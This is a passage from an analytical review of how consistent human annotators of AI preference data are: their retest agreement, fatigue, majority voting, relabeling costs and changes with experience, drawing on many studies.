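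Fatigue should have the opposite effect and make later choices noisier, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, note that economists often cite a single 1994 study in which noise rose over a series of up to 16 choices. The paper tests several newer surveys of up to 16 choices each and finds no general rise in noise, although the relative weights on different features did change. Some earlier studies it reviews found learning over the first six to ten choices and fatigue after that, while others found neither.

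Whether people answer by mail or online may matter as much as the number of questions. In *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, Savage and Waldman asked people about high-speed internet service. Mail respondents stayed consistent throughout, but online respondents' answers got worse. This may be relevant to annotators, who also work on screens, often for much longer.

Another reason for the mixed results is that people differ. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) show that the size of the measured effects depends on whether the analysis allows people to differ in their tastes and in how noisy their choices are. In their 2012 working paper, which used a survey about Polish forests, they add that the problem is worse when the analysis includes too few choices per person.

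*Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) shows that averaging across people can be misleading. The study asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland to make 16 choices about protecting rare fish. When the analysis assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, noise appeared highest in the last four choices. When it allowed for different groups, about two-thirds of people had stable tastes and stable noise. Tastes changed in about 17% of people, and noise changed in about as many. Instead of becoming more refined with practice, the choices of this last group were noisier in the ninth to twelfth rounds than in the first eight.

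A fall in a workforce's overall noise could likewise come from a minority of annotators. Campbell and colleagues also point out that the method can't distinguish a fall in a person's noise from a proportional increase in all her weights, which would happen if she came to care more about everything.

### Refinement, a simple rule or memory

A student who settles on a simple rule will also become more consistent. If she always picks the more expensive item, her choices cannot form a cycle, even if price is not what she cares about.

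The flagging method could even make her more thoughtful choices look like mistakes. Suppose she weighs everything for the first 20 choices and then applies the rule to the remaining 135. Her overall ranking will mostly reflect the rule, so the flags will fall mainly on the first 20. When the computer repeats those questions, she will apply the rule and reverse her earlier answers. The results would resemble Kingsley's, with more flags early and many reversals at the end.

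There is some evidence that people simplify their decisions in longer tasks. *Polarization of Tastes* (Gajderowicz and Grotkowska, 2019) studied 643 students and recent graduates in Poland who ranked sets of four job offers 144 times over nine online sessions. The average time per ranking fell from 71 seconds to 28 over the study. Participants put more weight on salary, so the money value of most other features fell. Each person's valuations kept shifting between stretches of the study by about as much as at the start, but differences between people grew.

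Gajderowicz and Grotkowska think that people were forming their preferences as they chose and moving toward a settled level. They note that this fits the discovered preference hypothesis, but also the theory that choosing something makes people like it more. People may also have followed a simple rule such as comparing salaries, which appeared as a number in every offer and were easy to compare in a hurry. Under all three explanations, preferences changed, so a model in which only the noise changes would miss much of what happened.

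In the fish survey, some people's later choices no longer showed any clear concern for the fish. Campbell and colleagues suspect that these people had changed how they processed the options. The chicken survey gives less support to the idea that people fall back on price, because willingness to pay rose for two features.

People may also become more consistent by changing how they decide, without adopting a rule. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who relied more on their emotional reactions chose more consistently between products. An annotator who stops deliberating and relies on her gut reactions might therefore become more consistent, whether or not those reactions help her pick the better response.

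A crude rule seems unlikely to fully explain the choices of Kingsley's students, because the goods were so different that few rules would settle most of the pairs. But 110 of the 155 choices were between a good and a sum of money, and to be consistent on those a student needs only a price in mind for each good. She may have reached those ten prices by careful reflection, or picked them on a whim and stuck to them, and her choices could be consistent either way.

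A better test is whether practice helps with a different task. In his dissertation, *An analysis of economic preferences and decision making*, Kingsley had people make paired comparisons before they stated buying and selling prices. The gap between the two prices shrank substantially but did not disappear. This favors the view that practice refines preferences, since a shortcut for getting through pairs quickly would not obviously narrow the gap. But the gap could also have narrowed because people settled on arbitrary prices during the comparisons.

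Memory is a weaker alternative explanation. Each pair came up only once in the main sequence, so students could not simply repeat an earlier answer. They could still use related answers, since someone who remembers choosing $200 over the concert tickets would know to choose $300 over them too. But students trying to repeat their earlier answers on the retest should have repeated the flagged ones too, and they reversed most of those. The chicken survey also counts against this explanation. If people had remembered their first eight answers, they should have been more consistent on all eight repeats, but most of the difference came from the first two choices.

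Kingsley expected students to reverse a flagged choice more often when the two items were far apart in their ranking, because such a choice looks like a clear mistake. They reversed it less often, which doesn't fit neatly with either memory or refinement. Those choices may have been more memorable, or the students may have had a reason that applied only to that pair, such as wanting parking more than a concert ticket because parking at the concert would be hopeless. In the second case, a single score per item cannot capture what they wanted, and more practice would not remove the inconsistency.

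### New pairs and long texts

Annotators differ from these participants mainly in how often they see the same item. Each of Kingsley's goods came up 20 times in the main sequence, nine times against other goods and 11 against money. In *Dynamics of choice during estimation of subjective value*, Robles-Sotelo, Roberts and Sanabria had 77 people choose between all pairs of 19 pictures of body wash. The participants responded faster the more often they had seen each picture. An annotator typically reads a response only once, so she cannot gradually work out what it is worth to her.

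Annotators may learn some of the lessons that carry over to new pairs faster than others. If two responses differed in value by $200 and an annotator's noise followed Kingsley's curve for private goods, she would choose the better one 73% of the time on her tenth label and 75% on her hundredth. Learning which qualities matter could take much longer, and she may have to start again when she moves from poems to code.

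Long texts make shortcuts more tempting. A student can take in "a meal at a restaurant" at a glance, while two long answers to a legal question may take ten minutes to read properly. If an annotator's time per pair falls by more than half, as it did for the people ranking job offers, she may have become better at spotting what matters, or she may have stopped reading to the end and started choosing the answer with the tidier layout. Either change could make her labels more consistent. To tell them apart, a developer could include some pairs in which the tidier answer contains a serious error near the end, and check whether she still catches it after several hundred labels.

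## Asking the same annotator again

A developer can ask an annotator to label the same pair more than once, both to measure how consistent she is and to correct her errors by majority vote. Measuring consistency takes only a sample of repeated pairs, but to correct errors the developer has to repeat every pair whose label it wants to improve. How many errors repetition can correct depends on why people change their answers.

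### How often people repeat their own judgments

The most direct measurement for AI responses is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its ten participants, who could not see their earlier choices, preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, so the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences.

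With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people took part. The measure is also strict, because a participant who first slightly preferred A and later chose the scale's midpoint, calling the responses equal, counted as inconsistent even though she had not switched to B.

Studies of other tasks give similar figures. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German-English bilinguals whether 96 texts were hateful, then asked them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same answer 74.5% of the time (kappa = 0.49).

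Individual scores ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone answering at random would match their earlier answers about half the time, so 20% is too low to be chance. The annotator who scored 20% may have mixed up the two labels in one of the rounds, so a very low score can come from a misunderstanding as well as from carelessness.

The 16 annotators in *Consistency is Key* matched their earlier labels 74.2% of the time after two weeks. The researchers had picked items on which previous annotators disagreed, so annotators would probably be more consistent on ordinary items. Annotators also changed 27% of their labels when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, which is not just a matter of taste.

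Two studies of kidney transplant decisions repeated the same comparisons many more times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Three of the six were easy and three were divisive. Participants chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the easy comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones.

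These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. If someone chooses her usual patient 86% of the time, two of her answers match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

Boerstler and colleagues also asked participants to confirm after each choice which patient would get the kidney, giving them a chance to correct slips. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so few of the reversals on the divisive comparisons can have been misclicks that they noticed right away.

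In a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favor. People who took longer to answer, or who weighed more factors, answered less consistently.

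The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session to see whether their overall priorities had changed. They then split the participants at the median on both measures. One group of 55 people often changed their answers to the repeated comparisons, but their priorities stayed fairly steady. For them, extra labels should help average out the noise.

Another 153 people were unstable on both measures. If their priorities changed, a majority vote across sessions would mix old views with new ones. But erratic answers also make the fitted priorities change, so some of these people may have given noisy answers while their actual priorities stayed the same.

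### Looking for repeats in existing datasets

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of similar prompts for which the same person had given scores. In PRISM, people score AI responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful requests to an AI are. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

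By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. In an appendix, the researchers find that about 55% of a much wider pool of PRISM pairs were inconsistent.

None of these figures is a true retest rate. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response both times. In the other 71, the annotator may have found one response better than the other.

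PluriHarms has no repeated prompts. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Such sensitivity to wording is a problem for training, but it is different from instability over time, because the same annotator might have given each prompt the same score a week later.

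The closest thing to a retest is a set of 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same response from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers read these cases and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real opinion | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
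| Measurement artifact: the annotator is confused or inattentive | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference that is still unsettled | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

We can infer little about preference data in general from these shares. The sample is small and includes only cases that were already inconsistent, so it can't show how often people score a response the same way twice.

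The researchers also had to infer what annotators were thinking from the content they rated. They reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. The annotators might have given other reasons, such as that a plain greeting may seem fine on its own but dull after a livelier one.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They counted annotators as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot across different prompts on the same theme, relative to how much their scores varied overall. By this standard, an annotator who sees a real difference between two prompts about self-harm looks less consistent than one who scores them alike.

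In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when the researchers drew annotators only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some of the flips may therefore come from using a different group of people, whether or not that group is more reliable.

The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering therefore favored stricter annotators, who are not necessarily better judges of harm. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

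### What 68% agreement can mean

Suppose an annotator gives the same label to 68% of repeated pairs, as in the memory study. If we ignore ties, two very different patterns could produce this figure.

She may have a preference on every pair, with the same chance of error each time. If errors are independent and each label matches her usual choice with probability q, the formula for retest agreement gives:

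q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

The solution is q = 0.8, so one label in five goes against her usual choice. Taking the majority of three labels raises the probability of matching her usual choice from 80% to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. With five labels, the probability is 94.2%.

Alternatively, she may have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and always label those the same way, while on the other 64% she in effect flips a coin. Half of her coin flips will match, so her overall agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 68%. A majority vote doesn't help in this case, because her labels on the firm pairs are already stable and the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip.

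Collecting a third label does not help tell these patterns apart. All three pairs of labels agree when the three labels match, and only one pair agrees when one label differs, so the rate at which two labels match determines how often all three match. If two labels match 68% of the time, all three match 52% of the time under either pattern.

With a fourth label, the predictions differ:

| Result | Equal errors on every pair | Settled pairs and coin flips |
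|---|---|---|
| Two labels match | 68% | 68% |
| Three labels all match | 52% | 52% |
| Four labels all match | 41.1% | 44% |
| Four labels split three to one | 43.5% | 32% |
| Four labels split evenly | 15.4% | 24% |

The share of pairs on which all four labels match is a weak test because 41.1% and 44% are so close. A study would need about 2,300 pairs, each with four labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The share of pairs whose labels split evenly is more informative, and about 150 pairs would be enough.

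Real annotators probably fall in between. Participants in the kidney studies were almost perfectly stable on easy comparisons, and their answers to divisive ones were still far from random. Majority voting helps most when people lean clearly one way but make mistakes. If an annotator chooses her usual option 80% of the time, taking the majority of three labels cuts her error rate from 20% to about 10%. If she chooses it only 60% of the time, the error rate falls only from 40% to 35%.

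The distinction also affects how accurate a reward model can be. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, and the participants themselves repeated 73.9% of theirs. If errors were equally likely on every pair, a perfect model that always predicted a participant's usual choice would be right 84.6% of the time, leaving plenty of room for improvement. If the reversals came only from pairs on which participants chose at random, a perfect model would be right 73.9% of the time, and the existing model would already be close to that limit. The paper has only 46 repeats of strong preferences, too few to tell which is the case.

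Developers also lose information if they keep only the majority label. If they keep all four labels, they can see which pairs have evenly split labels and treat those pairs as ties.

### Memory and the choice of interval

These calculations assume that the annotator judges the pair afresh each time, but she may remember what she chose before. Suppose she remembers and repeats a quarter of her earlier answers, and would otherwise match them 68% of the time. Her measured agreement with herself rises to 76%. Majority voting over her answers also becomes less useful, because she repeats some of her mistakes from memory.

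Researchers therefore try to disguise repeats. The kidney studies changed which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' features. Swapping sides also helps detect an annotator who always picks the response on the left, because that annotator will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same and perfectly inconsistent if it is reversed.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This suggests good stability, though evenly spread random ratings would also fall within one point of each other about half the time.

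Repeats can also be hidden among new items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied whether readers find the phrase "rather than" annoying in scientific papers. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses in two batches. In each batch, 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers.

One annotator gave the same label to 76% of the repeated items and the other to 84%. These percentages overstate the annotators' consistency, because both found most uses acceptable and would often have matched their earlier labels by chance. One of them also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase over time, so some of the changed labels may reflect a gradual shift in that annotator's standards.

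The right interval between labels is uncertain. *Consistency is Key* describes two studies that compared intervals. In one, people's ratings became less consistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. In the other, annotators matched words in a sentence with words in its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month.

The hate speech study found no further decline between two and eight weeks, though it had few data points. There is also some evidence that its annotators were not relying on memory of the wording. Half of the texts came back in the other language, and annotators were slightly more consistent on those (76.9%) than on texts in the same language (72.3%). Remembering the wording would more likely have had the opposite effect.

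Consistency can fall over time because annotators forget their earlier answers, or because their preferences or understanding of the task change. A short interval between labels can therefore make people look too consistent, while a long one mixes errors with real change. Using several intervals would help separate forgetting from real change. Memory should matter most in the first days or weeks, so a decline that continues long afterward would suggest that the annotator's judgments are changing.

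For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That many repeats can identify only the most erratic annotators, because with 20 repeats, someone whose true agreement rate is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%.

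### The same annotator or a different one

Developers often ask a different annotator for the second label. Some of the disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency, which can be mistaken for a difference in preferences. Even if two annotators had the same chance of choosing each label on every item, they would disagree with each other as often as each would disagree with herself if she labeled the items twice.

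In the hate speech study, two annotators disagreed on 35.8% of texts on average, while individuals changed 25.5% of their own answers when asked again. Individual inconsistency could therefore explain about 70% of the disagreement between people. In *Consistency is Key*, the figures were 33.3% and 25.8%, so inconsistency could explain nearly 80%. Developers who never ask an annotator the same question twice could easily overestimate how divided annotators are.

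Combining labels from several people can make verdicts more stable. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, the majority verdict of the 22 annotators stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, compared with 74.5% for the average individual. Under the equal-error assumption, 74.5% agreement means that each answer matches the person's usual choice 85% of the time. If all the annotators had the same usual choice and made errors independently, their majority verdict would almost never change. It changed on about one text in nine, so the group was probably close to evenly split on some texts.

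Asking the same annotator again gives a clearer picture of only that person's preferences, and other people may want something different. Extra labels should therefore come from the user when a system is tailored to one person, and from many people when a reward model is meant for the general public.

In *An Investigation of Preference Judging Consistency*, Phan Minh (2023) asked 40 people to compare search results on 30 health topics. The results suggest that one non-professional judge is not enough to evaluate a search engine.

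### Repeating old pairs or labeling new ones

Money spent on a repeated label can't go toward labeling a new pair. If the aim is only to measure consistency, the cost is small. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, where repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget.

Correcting errors costs much more, because collecting three labels for every pair triples the labeling cost. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis analyzed this trade-off in *Get Another Label?* (2008). They found that repeated labeling can improve models trained on noisy data but does not always, and that carefully choosing which items to relabel is generally better than relabeling everything.

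A simple calculation shows why new pairs are often the better choice for training. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two responses and can afford 3,000 labels, each of which is right 80% of the time. If preferences are split about evenly and the error rate is known, a label that is right with probability q is worth (2q − 1)² error-free labels for this purpose. There are two ways to spend the budget:

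- Labeling 3,000 pairs once is worth 3,000 × 0.36, or 1,080 error-free labels.
- Labeling 1,000 pairs three times and taking the majority is worth 1,000 × 0.627, or 627 error-free labels.

Labeling new pairs works better than relabeling the same ones because random errors on different pairs tend to cancel out. A reward model learns many general tendencies, so the same reasoning often applies to its training data.

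*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) offers similar evidence from search engines. With a fixed number of labels, labeling one relevant passage for every query produced better top search results than labeling several passages for fewer queries. But a language model supplied the labels, and the extra labels were for different passages, so the study is only an analogy for repeated labeling.

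Repeated labels are more valuable for testing a model than for training one. If test labels are right only 80% of the time, a perfect model will appear to be wrong on one pair in five. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels for each comparison. It trained on one randomly chosen label per comparison, to imitate typical data collection, and tested on the majority vote.

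The case for new pairs is weaker when errors are systematic, because additional labels will repeat the same mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset in which each human label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. This supports spending money on quality, although curation differs from asking the same annotator again.

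Developers also have to decide which new pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited budget is best spent on pairs whose two responses the current reward model scores almost equally. However, that study used a simulated annotator. Human labels on such pairs could be much noisier, since participants in the memory study repeated only 58.6% of their slight preferences.

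A pair that is difficult for the model may still be easy for a person. Developers could check this by asking annotators to label a small sample of these pairs twice. If each annotator's two labels usually match, people can see a difference that the model does not detect, and more labels for such pairs are probably worth buying. If the labels match only about half the time, the money would be better spent on other pairs.

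## Whether experienced annotators judge more consistently

A retest measures how consistent an annotator is during one stretch of work, so researchers have to compare an early stretch with a late one to learn whether experience makes her more consistent. They also have to choose what to measure, because her speed, her confidence, her agreement with her own earlier labels and her agreement with colleagues can change separately as she gains experience. For example, an annotator who starts picking the longer response every time will work faster and contradict herself less, but she will agree more with her colleagues only if they also favor long responses.

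### Before and after 175 texts

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, came closest to measuring all four. They had 25 people read AI-written dialogues about attempts to influence teenagers and mark which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared in each. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week.

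| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Certainty about answers (five-point scale) | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement between non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |

Alpha works like kappa but here gives partial credit when two people's lists of techniques overlap.

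The annotators clearly became faster. They had read the 30 texts before, which probably saved some time, but they also sped up on the new texts in between. By the end they were also more confident in their own competence, yet on a workload questionnaire they reported more effort and frustration and thought they had performed worse. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had learned enough to notice their own mistakes.

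Overall, agreement between annotators hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The small rise among experts is weak evidence because only one psychologist and one communication specialist labeled each text.

The study measured how consistently annotators agreed with themselves, but not whether that consistency rose over time. Comparing each person's first and last labels gave an average alpha of 0.442, with experts at 0.514 and non-experts at 0.394. The researchers would have needed a second retest at the end to detect a rise. A low score is also ambiguous here, because an annotator who has learned something should change some of her labels.

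On average, annotators kept only 65% of their original technique labels, though the total number stayed almost the same (1,821 and then 1,816). In the last round, they used the category "Liking" about 25% less often and "Labeling" about 46% more often. Careless mistakes would not normally produce such shifts, so the annotators' understanding of the categories had probably changed. It is harder to say whether it had improved, because the dialogues have no correct answers to score against.

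Practice may not have caused the change either, because the researchers held a calibration session after the first round to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They avoided discussing any particular text, but the session could still have affected how people used the categories.

The later labels were slightly more useful for AI. When the researchers gave a language model 30 labeled examples and asked it to label the middle texts, its answers overlapped more with the annotators' majority labels if the examples came from the last round (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). With only three examples, there was nearly no difference. A smaller model that they trained directly on the labels improved from 0.268 to 0.275. But the test labels, like the later examples, were made after the calibration session. The later examples may have helped because they followed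 the same conventions as the test, whether or not those conventions were better.

### A fall in agreement over seven batches

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found that agreement between annotators can fall steeply as they label more. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets and then labeled the rest in seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at 20% for five labels, so two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

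The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine, but this does not seem to explain the fall in agreement. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their pace had leveled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students became less engaged. One sign is that their runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. But runs would average about 1.6 anyway if tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels came in random order. A batch with more negative tweets would produce longer runs even from an attentive annotator.

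The strongest predictor of agreement was how much time passed between the first and last annotator's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Batch order could explain part of this pattern. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so tweets with short gaps probably come mostly from the early batches. Anything else that changed during the project would then look like an effect of the gap. For example, the researchers point out that the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines. But batch order can't explain all of it, because kappa for the first batch was 0.92, not 0.98.

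The number of tweets in each row suggests another explanation. The three students labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, or within a few tweets at their usual pace, and only 120 others within the same hour. People who merely happened to be working on the same afternoon would seldom stay that close. The simplest explanation is that the students went through the list together and perhaps discussed their answers, which they could do even though the labeling software hid their colleagues' labels.

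A kappa of 0.98 also seems too high for annotators working independently on a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. When people were asked twice whether a text was hateful, they gave the same answer only about 75% of the time. Abdulmumin and colleagues did not test whether the annotators had worked together. They suggest instead that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways.

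If the students did work together early on, agreement could have fallen without anyone becoming a worse annotator. Suppose they labeled 80% of the first batch together, with a kappa of 0.98, and the rest separately, with a kappa of 0.65. This version of kappa averages across tweets, so the batch as a whole would score:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.91

If they labeled every tweet in the last batch separately, it would score 0.65. That is most of the observed fall.

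The researchers recommend short deadlines for each batch and, where possible, shared sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. If agreement was high because people shared answers, such sessions would raise agreement without improving the labels. The researchers have released the timestamps, so others could check whether agreement still falls from batch to batch among tweets with similar time gaps between labels.

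### Months of crowd work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) is a much larger study. It followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for three to nine months. Some workers described images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and others checked those questions and answers.

Quality changed little with experience among people who completed at least 100 tasks. Other workers judged 97.9% of their image descriptions correct at the start and 96.6% at the end. For questions and answers, the figures were 88.4% and 87.5%. The checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at first and 89.0% at the end, while their average time per check fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to 3.4.

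A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy near the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average, although Hata and colleagues noticed a brief learning curve in many workers' first few tasks. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labeling time fell over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. Kingsley's students also made most of their estimated gain in the first few choices.

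But accuracy can stay stable even when effort declines. About 7% of the people describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, settled into writing generic sentences that would fit almost any picture, and their work still counted as correct.

The stable workers were also the ones who stayed. Only 657 of the 2,674 people describing images and 177 of the 3,913 checkers reached 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also tested how workers respond to standards by requiring an accuracy of either 96% or 70% on questions with known answers. Some workers could see their current score and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so workers did not adjust their effort to the standard. Of the 267 who faced the 96% standard and could see their score, 200 quit once it fell below that level.

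A workforce can appear to be learning when its less accurate annotators leave. Suppose five annotators are right 90% of the time and five are right 70% of the time, for an average of 80%. If four of the weaker ones quit, the average rises to about 87%, although nobody has improved.

### Tasks with right answers

Individual annotators can improve with practice when a task has correct answers. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Accuracy tended to rise during the task, and people needed less and less time per image. The images appeared in random order, so the later ones were no easier. However, most of the gain came on accessible entrances, which people already judged more accurately than inaccessible ones.

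Precise rules raised accuracy about six times as much as previous annotation experience did. People who received such rules, for example about steps and handrails, were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for those who received only a general standard. This comparison somewhat favors the rules because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct.

In *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023), annotators' F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false labels, also rose by 6.8 points between training and the last three rounds. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022) reports that people who labeled texts in a language they were learning scored 4% to 7% higher on language tests before their last session than before their first. However, these tests measured their knowledge of the language rather than how well they labeled.

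How far this applies to preference data depends on what annotators are comparing. Checking which of two programs contains a bug is much like judging wheelchair access, and an annotator can get better at it. But there is no answer key for which of two jokes is funnier, so even a large change in an annotator's choices would not show that she had improved.

### Other things that change over time

Even if no annotators leave, early and late labels may come from different people when a project recruits in stages. Researchers did this for *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews. The later recruits passed fewer quality checks and took longer, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Someone comparing early and late labels in such a project might conclude that annotators get worse with experience. The researchers recruited everyone at once for their later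 studies.

An annotator's judgments may also change between sessions for reasons unrelated to practice. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of the phrase "rather than", one annotator labeled 5.6% of uses in recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. Practice should have changed it gradually, so something between the batches is a more likely cause. The team had analyzed the first batch before labeling the second, which could have drawn the annotator's attention to the phrase. The items came in random order, so the second batch is unlikely to have contained more annoying sentences. Differences between batches are a bigger problem in commercial work, because developers often replace the models whose responses annotators compare. If the new responses are closer in quality, agreement will fall even if the annotators have improved.

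Fatigue can also hide learning. If an annotator gains five points of accuracy from practice but loses five from tiredness, her measured accuracy will stay the same. A day off should help to separate the two effects, since it reduces tiredness but leaves most learning intact.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that strain may change what annotators reward. For instance, someone who has spent weeks reading about violence and self-harm might come to favor responses that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to advice.

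Their basic model is simple. Let p be the usual probability of choosing the comforting response, f the share of labels that come from annotators under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. The overall probability is then:

p + f × δ

If p is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the result is 53%. More labels won't remove this shift, because the errors are all in the same direction. If strain affects colleagues in the same way, they may agree more often, and a developer could mistake this for a benefit of experience.

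This is still a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. They predict that an annotator's preference for comforting responses will grow with exposure to distressing material, but testing this requires companies' records on individual annotators. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

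### How little is known about preference labels

None of these studies of changes over time involved people choosing the better of two AI responses. No published study seems to have followed the same annotators through weeks of such comparisons and measured their agreement with themselves both early and late. Existing datasets can't easily fill the gap because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the widely used ones lack the repeats or timing information needed to study change.

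*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is one of the few papers that track quality over long sessions of side-by-side comparisons. It reports that quality declined less with its proposed answer format. But only five annotators used each format, and all attended regular calibration sessions, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of experience itself.

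In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of experience, years of legal practice. They asked 51 lawyers to compare pieces of AI-written legal work designed to be excellent, good or intermediate. Lawyers with at most three years of practice chose the version designed to be better about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more.

The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length rather than worse at judging. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. When the researchers made the weaker version longer instead and asked some of the lawyers to judge again, the share of choices for the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The groups were also small, with three lawyers in the most junior and seven in the most senior. And years of legal practice could have quite different effects from practice at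 labeling.

### An experiment that would isolate experience

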